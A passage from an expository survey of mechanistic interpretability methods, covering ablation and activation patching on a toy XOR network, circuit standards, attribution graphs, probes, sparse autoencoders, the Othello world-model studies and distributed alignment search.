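These choices can lead to opposite conclusions. In the XOR network at a = 1, b = 0, the hidden units are h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, and the output is 1. Setting h1 to zero changes the output to 0, while setting h2 to zero changes nothing because it is already zero. Over all inputs, h1 averages 1 and h2 averages 1/4, so mean ablation of h1 changes nothing, while mean ablation of h2 lowers the output to 1/2. On this input, zero ablation suggests that only h1 matters, and mean ablation suggests that only h2 does. Resampling is less prone to such coincidences. Replacing h1 with its value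 on a random input changes the output half of the time, and doing the same with h2 changes it a quarter of the time.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a similar conflict in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answering multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected units to zero cut the model's preference for the correct letter by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random units had almost no effect. But replacing the selected units' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. These units have nearly the same activation for every question, so zeroing them removed a constant that the answer depends on, not information about a particular city.

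*Activation patching* is a more controlled form of resampling, in which the researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
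3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.

If the third run brings back "Paris", the component matters to the answer. To measure how much, let LD be the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The share of the output difference that the patch restores is

(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted),

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it restores the clean result completely.

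Patching can only find components that deal with whatever differs between the prompts. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), patching between the Colosseum and the Louvre locates the components that handle the landmark, while patching between English and Italian versions of one sentence locates those that handle the language. The results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Some researchers add random noise to the vectors of its key words instead of swapping the words. When Zhang and Nanda looked for the layers where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, noise produced a peak two to five times as high as swapping did. They recommend swapping, because noise may break the model's usual mechanisms.

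The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is enough to restore the answer. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the answer depends on that component. If component C responds when either A or B does, corrupting only one of them has no effect because the other still activates C, so the second test misses both. The first test finds both, because restoring either one restores C. If C responds only when both A and B do, the second test finds them and the first misses them.

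### Patching the XOR network

The clean input is a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, with output 1, and the corrupted input is a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, with output 0. If we replace the logit difference in the formula with the output, the denominator is 1 − 0 = 1, so the share restored equals the patched output.

| Units patched with clean values | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output and share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
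| h3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| h1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| h2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| h1 and h2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Patching h3 changes nothing because its output weight is zero. Patching h2 alone restores 200 per cent of the difference, and patching h1 alone moves the output away from its clean value. Barez and colleagues warn that scores above 1 and below 0 also occur in real models and complicate the analysis. Here, the output adds h1 and subtracts twice h2, and both units are lower by 1 in the clean run. Restoring h1 therefore lowers the output by 1, and restoring h2 raises it by 2. These effects add up to the joint effect because the output is a weighted sum, but they might not if another non-linear layer followed.

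No real input produces both h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, because h1 = 2 only when a and b are both 1, and h2 = 0 only when they are not. The network also never outputs 2 in normal use, but a researcher who only checked whether the output was closer to 1 than to 0 might miss this and conclude that h2 is enough to restore the answer. Like marginal averaging, patching can put a network into an unnatural state, where its behavior may not reveal how it normally works.

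### Circuits and the standards for judging them

Patching components one by one identifies those that affect the output. To find the circuit that connects them, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) proposes an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output, patches each incoming connection, and drops those whose effect is below some threshold. It then repeats this for the components that feed the remaining connections. ACDC needs a separate forward pass for every connection it tests. A faster method uses gradients to estimate the effects of all connections from two forward passes and one backward pass.

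In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues set three standards for a circuit while studying how GPT-2 Small continues sentences such as "John and Mary went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

- *Faithfulness*: the circuit does the task about as well as the whole model when everything outside it is ablated.
- *Completeness*: the circuit leaves nothing out. If someone ablates any part of it, the rest of the circuit should perform like the whole model with the same part ablated.
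- *Minimality*: every component contributes, at least once some of the others are gone.

In the XOR network, h1 and h2 form a circuit that meets all three standards. Adding h3 would violate only minimality. The example in which C responds to either A or B shows why completeness is a separate requirement. A circuit made of A and C is faithful because it still produces the output when B is ablated. But it is incomplete, because ablating A stops this circuit from producing the output, while the whole model still produces it through B. The circuit of A, B and C is complete, and it is also minimal because A becomes essential once B is ablated.

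A strict test of completeness requires ablating every subset of a circuit, and a circuit of 20 components has over a million subsets. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and they typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda write that researchers do not usually claim to have found the smallest possible circuit.

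Even when a circuit passes these tests, the explanation of it can be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. "The network checks whether a and b differ" is behaviourally faithful to the XOR network because it predicts every output, but it is not explanatorily faithful, because the hidden layer counts how many of the two bits are 1 and applies a correction when both are.

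### An attribution graph from Dallas to Austin

Attention heads and whole layers often do several unrelated jobs, so a circuit made of them can be hard to read. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which are built from smaller, more readable features. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's commercial chatbot model. In one example, the model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

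They first built a *replacement model*, which keeps the original model's attention but replaces its blocks of ordinary units with a more readable cross-layer transcoder. This relative of the sparse autoencoder is trained to imitate what those blocks compute. It had 30 million features, of which only a few hundred were active on a typical token. In tests on a smaller model with 18 layers, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts.

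The replacement model is not accurate enough to explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct it for each prompt. They hold the attention patterns fixed at their original values and add an *error term* wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original. The corrected model matches the original exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that it does so only on that prompt. The error terms guarantee the match, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

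The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. An edge from a source s to a target t has the strength

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the weight that connects the two on this prompt. If a "Texas" feature had an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, the edge between them would have a strength of 2. With attention fixed, a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. Error terms have no incoming edges, so a researcher cannot trace them any further back.

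Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They rescale the edges into each node so that their sizes sum to 1. To calculate a node's influence on the output, they multiply the edges along each path from the node to the output and add up the products. For example, if "Dallas" supplied 60 per cent of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplied 50 per cent of the input to "say Austin", this path would contribute 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the influence of "Dallas" on "say Austin". Removing the nodes with little influence typically leaves a tenth of all nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20 per cent. The researchers label the remaining features by reading the texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

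In the finished graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and both routes lead to "say Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so the replacement model uses both two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the original model to check that it does this too. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This swap is the most convincing test because the graph predicted a specific new answer, not just some change.

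Other parts of the validation are weaker. These interventions hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects on features before that layer agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the final output. In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graphs with the effect of ablating the first, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also found that the corrected replacement model predicted the effects of a disturbance fairly well one layer later, but much less well after several layers.

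The graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and the published examples come from those successes. One major cause of failure is that the graphs hold attention patterns fixed and so don't explain them. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it chose option B because features marked B as correct, but not how it had recognised 1945 as the right year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. Error terms can also hide the mechanism. In the graph for a request for malware written in scrambled text, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error terms.

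### Backup components

Some components look unimportant under ablation because others compensate for their loss. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. When the researchers ablated them, other heads that normally contribute little began copying the name instead. Researchers call this the Hydra effect, and one study found that it makes up for about 70 per cent of the loss. If a head raises the correct token's logit by 10, ablating it would then lower that logit by only about 3.

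Heimersheim and Nanda reply that the remaining 30 per cent is usually large enough to notice. That helps a researcher find the head, but the head's measured importance is far too low, and an automated search that ignored effects below 5 would discard it. Path patching reduces the problem by letting a patch affect only one chosen target. If that target is the output, the researcher can measure the head's direct contribution before the backups respond.

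If the backups compensated completely, changing the head alone would never change the output. The head and its backups together would be a driving feature, but the head by itself would not.

### Unnatural states and dormant pathways

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that unnatural states are hard to avoid. Suppose that the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius r. A patch might combine the first unit's value at the disc's rightmost point with the second unit's value at its top. The result lies √(r² + r²) ≈ 1.41r from the centre, well outside the disc. With enough patches, some results will fall outside the natural region unless it is a box whose sides line up with the units. The researchers also found unnatural states in practice with three common kinds of intervention.

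Grant and colleagues consider such a state harmless if later layers ignore what is unusual about it, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use. Adding the unit ReLU(h1 − 2·h2 − 1) to the XOR network illustrates the second case. The unit is zero on all eight inputs because h1 − 2·h2 never exceeds 1, but the patch that produces h1 = 2 and h2 = 0 raises the unit's value to 1. If the unit fed into the output, the patching result would include an effect absent from the network's normal operation.

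A hidden pathway can also produce exactly the answer a researcher expects. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units. The first unit equals x, but the output ignores it. The second is always 0, though the output would count it double. The third equals x and does the real work:

output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + h3.

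The hidden activations (h1, h2, h3) are (0, 0, 0) for x = 0 and (1, 0, 1) for x = 1. A researcher runs the network on x = 0 and patches in the value from x = 1, but only along the direction that weights h1 and h2 equally. This adds 1/2 to both, giving (1/2, 1/2, 0) and an output of 1. The patch works by activating h2, a dormant unit that is 0 for both inputs, although the result makes it look as if the network stores x along the patched direction.

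There are two ways to detect this. One is to remove the part of the direction that does not affect the output. In the example, this leaves only h2, which is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears. The other is to patch all of h1 and h2, which gives (1, 0, 0) and an output of 0. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a similar contrast in a language model, where patching one direction in a layer reduced the logit difference by 46.7 per cent, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8 per cent. However, a validated direction also had a larger effect than patching everything at the same place, so this comparison is not conclusive by itself.

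Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful, and disputed how often the illusion arises in practice. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied the illusion by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the researchers knew which successful interventions depended on them. Two common measures of how far a patched activation lies from natural ones scored no higher than 0.62 at identifying those interventions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

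A better test limits the later units to the values they take in normal runs with the same answer, then checks how much of the decision remains. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when a pathway pushed individual units outside their usual range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, the test flagged at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions. In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30 per cent of successes in one grammar task, where an algorithm had searched for a subspace that controls the answer but could not use the directions that actually carry it. Dormant pathways therefore look like a greater danger when an algorithm searches for a successful patch than when a researcher copies a whole activation. The test could still have missed pathways that keep every unit within its range.

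### Several circuits for one behaviour

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports a search through every candidate explanation of some very small networks. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

A demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire prompted Yavuz to look for the same problem in language models. In the demonstration, removing 18 units from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random units did not. Yavuz chose groups of 12 units in three smaller models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The questions had two steps, such as going from the film to its hero and then to the villain. Patching in activations from the first step alone made the models prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28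 of 32 cases.

Changing the answer rarely required the whole group. For *The Lion King*, four units were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no unit in common could each change the answer. Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident, although Yavuz noticed this pattern only after seeing some of the data. Activations from unrelated questions also weakened the correct answer considerably, so part of the effect came from disruption rather than from introducing "Simba".

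Researchers' choices also affect which circuit they find. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes evidence that different sentence templates for Wang and colleagues' task lead to systematically different circuits. These circuits may be versions of a single mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a study in which circuits with different structures implemented the same computation. But the circuits compared in *Explanation Multiplicity* itself were not functionally interchangeable, so researchers have to test for a shared mechanism rather than assume one.

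Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and none of these is the only correct description. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This standard works well when two circuits describe a network at different levels of detail. It is less helpful when the circuits consist of the same kind of component and imply different results for an ablation, but researchers can then run the ablation. Yavuz found two separate subsets, and changing either one changes the answer. A researcher who had found only one could correctly say that changing it changes the answer, but not that it is the only subset that does this.

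## How an activation encodes a target feature

Copying an activation from one run to another can show that the activation affects the output, but not how it encodes information. A layer might encode the fact that Dallas is in Texas in one unit or in a pattern across thousands of units. Anyone who wants to monitor or edit that fact needs to know which.

### Units, directions and curves

The simplest encoding is a single unit, such as h3, which copies c in the XOR network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "privileged bases hypothesis" for the idea that networks generally store information in individual units.

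By contrast, a XOR b lies along the direction (1, −2, 0), so a linear reader can recover it. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, networks generally encode features in directions, or in flat subspaces that a few directions span. A single unit is a special case of a direction. For example, h3 corresponds to (0, 0, 1).

Some features need more than one direction. A network could encode the days of the week, numbered d = 0 to 6, as seven points on a circle:

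(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)).

When the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, Saturday lies next to Sunday, and moving three days ahead means rotating by three sevenths of a turn. Projecting the points onto a single line can put days from opposite sides of the circle close together. A linear classifier that reads both coordinates can still pick out any one day, because a straight line can separate any one of the seven points from the other six. A network may contain such a circle without using it to calculate. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that the language model Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

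Other codes require a nonlinear reader. In 2024 Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol's identity in a direction and its position in the order of magnitude. Suppose there are two symbols, A and B, and each successive position counts a tenth as much as the one before. The sequence A, B, A becomes 1.01 along the A direction and 0.1 along the B direction. To tell whether the third symbol is A, a reader has to check the second decimal place of the A value. A single cut-off on that value can't do this, because the third symbol is A at 0.01 and 0.11 but not at 0.10.

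Researchers disagree about how common nonlinear codes are, partly because they use "nonlinear" differently. Sutter and colleagues cite work by Joshua Engels and colleagues on multi-dimensional features as evidence of nonlinear encoding. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, classify the same features as linear, and know of no pretrained large language model in which a nonlinear code plays a causal role. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability journal, argues that existing methods would need little change to handle multi-dimensional features, but that researchers would have to start over for codes that do not behave linearly.

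### Superposition

A layer with 1,000 units can have at most 1,000 directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but it can have many more that are nearly perpendicular. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they have units.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two units that represent five concepts. In an evenly spaced version of the example, the concepts are arrows of length 1, each 72 degrees from the next, with "dog", "apple" and "heart" in consecutive positions. Projecting the activation onto the "dog" arrow gives 1 when only "dog" is present, 0.31 when only a neighbour such as "apple" is, and −0.81 when only a farther concept such as "heart" is. A ReLU unit that subtracts 0.31 from this projection is positive for "dog" alone and zero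 for any other concept alone.

The scheme gives wrong readings when concepts occur together. The arrows for "dog" and "heart" add up to an arrow of length 0.62 that points exactly along "apple". The "apple" reading is then 0.62, while the readings for the two concepts present are only 0.19 each. Superposition therefore works best for features that are rarely present at the same time. Researchers at Anthropic tested the idea on a very small network that had to represent 400 features with 30 units.

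### Linear probes and their controls

A linear probe tests for a direction that predicts a target feature. But with enough parameters and training data, the probe may learn to do the task instead of finding an answer the network has already computed.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect when a probe has memorised its labels. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the researcher gives every word a random but fixed label, so that "table" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3. The network cannot have represented these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word. Suppose one probe scores 97 per cent on parts of speech and 92 per cent on the control task, while a simpler one scores 96 and 70. The simpler probe provides better evidence about the network, because its two scores differ by 26 points instead of 5.

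Elena Voita and Ivan Titov suggested in 2020 that researchers measure *description length*, the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations. One way to calculate it is to train the probe on a growing share of the examples and have it predict each new batch before seeing the labels. Every label then costs

−log₂ p(correct label) bits,

where p is the probability that the probe gave it at that point. With two equally common labels, sending 1,000 of them without using the activations takes about 1,000 bits. A probe that reaches 95 per cent accuracy after 50 examples gives a much shorter description than one that needs 800, although their final accuracy is the same. Description length thus measures how easily a probe can extract a feature, much as usable information does, but it also counts the effort of learning to read it.

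Researchers also compare probes on a trained network with probes on one that still has its random starting weights, because even random layers preserve a lot of the input.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find a feature that someone has thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its directions without labels. Anthropic (2023) argued that the individual unit is not a natural unit for human understanding, and used a sparse autoencoder to decompose a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features. Some responded to DNA sequences, legal language or Hebrew text.

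The autoencoder turns an activation x into a long list f of feature strengths, then rebuilds x from them:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

The columns of W₂ are the dictionary's directions. Training adjusts both tables of weights to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is an L1 penalty on the total strength of the features, which favours reconstructions that use few of them. The directions must keep a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

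A larger λ gives a sparser description but a worse reconstruction. Suppose x is exactly one dictionary direction of length 1, so the correct strength is 1. If only that feature is active, with strength f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2 when λ is below 2. With λ = 0.2 the feature's strength is 0.9, and with λ = 2 or more it is 0.

The penalty can also select the wrong features. In the five-concept example, "dog" and "heart", with a total strength of 2, produce the same activation as "apple" at a strength of 0.62. Both descriptions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the penalty favors "apple" because its strength is lower. Sparsity is a good guide only if the network's features are sparse. *Position* (2026), a paper about unstated assumptions in interpretability, adds that researchers who use sparse autoencoders assume that the features do not split into simpler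 ones. It cites Leask and colleagues, who found that the assumed dictionary of basic features could not be recovered in practice.

### Disentanglement

A representation is *disentangled* if it keeps separate factors of the input in separate units or groups of units. A disentangled network for photographs of faces might have one unit for the angle of the head and another for the lighting, so that changing one leaves the other alone. A related measure is *total correlation*, the number of bits that the units share with one another:

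TC = H(T₁) + … + H(Tₙ) − H(T₁, …, Tₙ).

Total correlation is zero if the units are statistically independent. In the XOR network, h1, h2 and h3 have entropies of 1.5, 0.81 and 1 bits, which add up to 3.31, while the whole layer has an entropy of 2.5. The total correlation is the difference, 0.81 bits, all of it between h1 and h2, because h1 determines h2.

Some researchers add total correlation to a network's training loss to encourage disentanglement, but a low value does not guarantee that the units match the factors of interest. If a and b are independent fair bits, a layer that stores a XOR b in one unit and b in the other has a total correlation of zero, yet neither unit alone contains any information about a. Total correlation can also be above zero when each unit matches exactly one factor, if the factors themselves are correlated. For example, a layer with one unit for a patient's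 age and another for blood pressure has a positive total correlation because blood pressure tends to rise with age.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses a causal criterion instead. Each concept should have its own block of coordinates, and intervening on that block should have the same effect as intervening on the concept.

### A network that plays Othello

Two Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves such as "A4", without the board or the rules, and learned to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal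 in 0.01 per cent of cases, down from 93 per cent before training.

Memorising games could not explain this. Li and colleagues trained a network only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. On games that began with the fourth, its predictions were still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for the untrained network. They concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

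In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a linear representation of the board by relabelling each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. They used these labels because the network predicts moves for both players in turn. The table gives the highest accuracy at any layer.

| Reader | Labels | Best accuracy |
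|---|---|---|
| Guess the commonest state of each square | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The labels make such a difference because a disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, which makes black the XOR of "mine" and "White to move". A linear probe cannot compute black from those two facts, but a nonlinear probe can, which is probably why the first experiments suggested a complicated code. A linear probe can therefore fail because the researcher chose a slightly different target from the one the network encodes.

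Both teams tested whether the board representation drives the predictions. On 1,000 positions, they altered activations to change the state of one square, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Li and colleagues used repeated gradient steps through the nonlinear probe, while Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction at each layer. Predictions from unaltered activations contained an average of 2.72 errors relative to the altered board. The gradient method reduced this to 0.12 and addition reduced it to 0.10. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02 errors.

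The linear code also revealed part of how the network works. The direction for "A4 is empty" is almost opposite to the information that first-layer attention heads pass on after someone plays A4. Some heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others only to the opponent's. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that work on the network has found that it first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to choose legal moves.

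The evidence does not fully support that two-step account. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found correct move predictions at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. The encoded board still affects move predictions late in the game, since changing it left an average of only 0.11 errors.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked the probes against stricter floors, where a floor is the accuracy achievable from simpler information. The linear black-and-white probe scored 0.745, which is below the floor achievable from only where discs have been placed, so it provides no evidence that the network tracks colour. The linear "mine" and "yours" probe scored 0.986, which is 92 per cent of the way from its floor to the maximum.

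Other studies have extended the finding to different networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer transformer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello. They matched the models' board features without labelled examples, with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and found that the models had learned similar features.

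### Distributed alignment search

Probing and intervening were separate steps in the Othello experiments. *Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, combines them by looking directly for a subspace whose exchange between runs has a predicted effect. It has four steps:

1. Write down a hypothesis about how the network solves a task, as a small algorithm with named intermediate variables.
2. Choose two inputs, a base and a source. Work out what the algorithm would output for the base if one variable had the value it takes for the source.
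3. Run the network on the base, but replace the part of its activation that lies in some subspace with the corresponding part from the source.
4. Adjust the subspace, leaving the network's weights alone, until the network's output matches the algorithm's as often as possible.

The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of new pairs on which the two outputs match. In the original method, the researcher chooses the size of the subspace. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes boundless DAS, a later version that also learns the size.

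The XOR network shows how this differs from probing. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network computes a XOR b and outputs it. The base input (1, 0, 1) has the hidden activation (1, 0, 1), and the source input (1, 1, 0) has (2, 1, 0). Their readings along (1, −2, 0) are 1 and 0. Replacing the base's reading with the source's, while leaving everything at right angles to that direction unchanged, gives (0.8, 0.4, 1). The output is then 0.8 − 2 × 0.4 = 0, as the algorithm predicts. The same replacement gives the predicted output for every pair of inputs.

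A probe might instead have found (1, −3, 0), which also classifies every row correctly. But if the base has a = b = 1 and the source has a = b = 0, exchanging along this direction raises the output from 0 to 0.7, although XOR is 0 for both inputs. With outputs rounded to 0 or 1, the direction's interchange accuracy is 94 per cent instead of 100. DAS can therefore distinguish the direction that the network uses from one that only predicts the answer.

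Geiger and colleagues describe an earlier application to a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The network sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. No group of units in the trained network corresponded to these intermediate results, but rotating a layer's coordinates revealed them.

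Like patching, DAS can put a network into an unnatural state. Grant and colleagues observed this in practice with three methods, including DAS. In the example above, the activation (0.8, 0.4, 1) never occurs naturally, because h1 is always a whole number.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

DAS assumes that the network encodes each variable linearly. To allow for nonlinear codes, the rotation can be replaced with a more flexible reversible function, which Sutter and colleagues call an alignment map. They prove that if this map is unrestricted, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the same task, under a few further assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must retain all the information about the input and be able to produce every output, and the network must have enough units in the right order to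 hold the algorithm's variables.

The result holds because of the requirement about retention. If an activation identifies the whole input, an unrestricted map can recover the input and calculate whatever variables the algorithm calls for. After an exchange, the map can also supply an activation that makes the network produce the required output. The researcher then attributes to the network calculations that the map performed.

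Unlike the theorem, the experiments covered networks that cannot do the task. On the task with two pairs of objects, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as maps and achieved more than 80 per cent interchange accuracy in a randomly initialised network. Using sentences like those about John, Mary and the drink, they also tested an algorithm that uses the order of the names to decide which one to output. It matched randomly initialised Pythia language models of every size almost perfectly. In the largest, with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map gave an almost perfect match throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

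Researchers who consider only linear maps could miss a nonlinear code, but allowing any map makes success meaningless. Sutter and colleagues point out that the unresolved debate over probes concerned the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They suspect the results favour linear encoding, because linear maps follow the model's own performance more closely, but say they cannot justify this intuition formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may partly learn the task.

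Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it makes the method useless. They consider a circuit that compares the first pair of objects, works out the final answer directly from all four objects, and never compares the second pair separately. Anyone who knows the result of the first comparison and the final answer can deduce the result of the second. A suitable map can therefore match this circuit to the algorithm that makes both comparisons. They grant that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map allows a person to control the circuit exactly as the algorithm predicts. But they do not think every true claim of this kind explains much.

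In their view, a good explanation should also predict behaviour on new inputs. For example, if a child really compares each pair and then compares the results, the child should still be able to do the task when arrows replace the faces in the second pair. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle variations of a task, such as using prices in Turkish lira.

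One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. The nonlinear map failed when the training and test sentences shared no names. But their maps did generalise to new examples of the same kind, so an ordinary held-out test set is too weak a check. The test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in some way that the algorithm treats as irrelevant.

Another reply is to restrict the hypotheses. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes taking the variables from established linguistic rules, such as vowel harmony. This would keep researchers from searching arbitrary algorithms, but a sufficiently flexible map could still match a network to a linguistic rule that the network does not use.

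### Are single neurons understandable after all?

Superposition and sparse autoencoders became popular largely because single units, usually called neurons, seemed impossible to interpret. When Anthropic's researchers scored neurons in a one-layer model for interpretability in 2023, the median score was 0 out of 14. In late 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early.

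*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that circuits built from neurons can be as sparse as those built from sparse-autoencoder features. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of Goodfire, made a broader claim. In many current models a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata judged these two "poles" separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on how much weight one gives to weak activations and on what counts as one job.

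Cammarata attributes much of the apparent disorder in neurons to the way they start with one meaning and gradually extend it to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things. Cammarata also reports that improvements to the architecture of InceptionV1, an image model that provided early evidence for superposition, made at least 99 per cent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

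In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in a newer Qwen model. Among those neurons, removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate it, though this test was fairly easy because the alternatives were random passages. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. They also found some neurons that had several unrelated functions.

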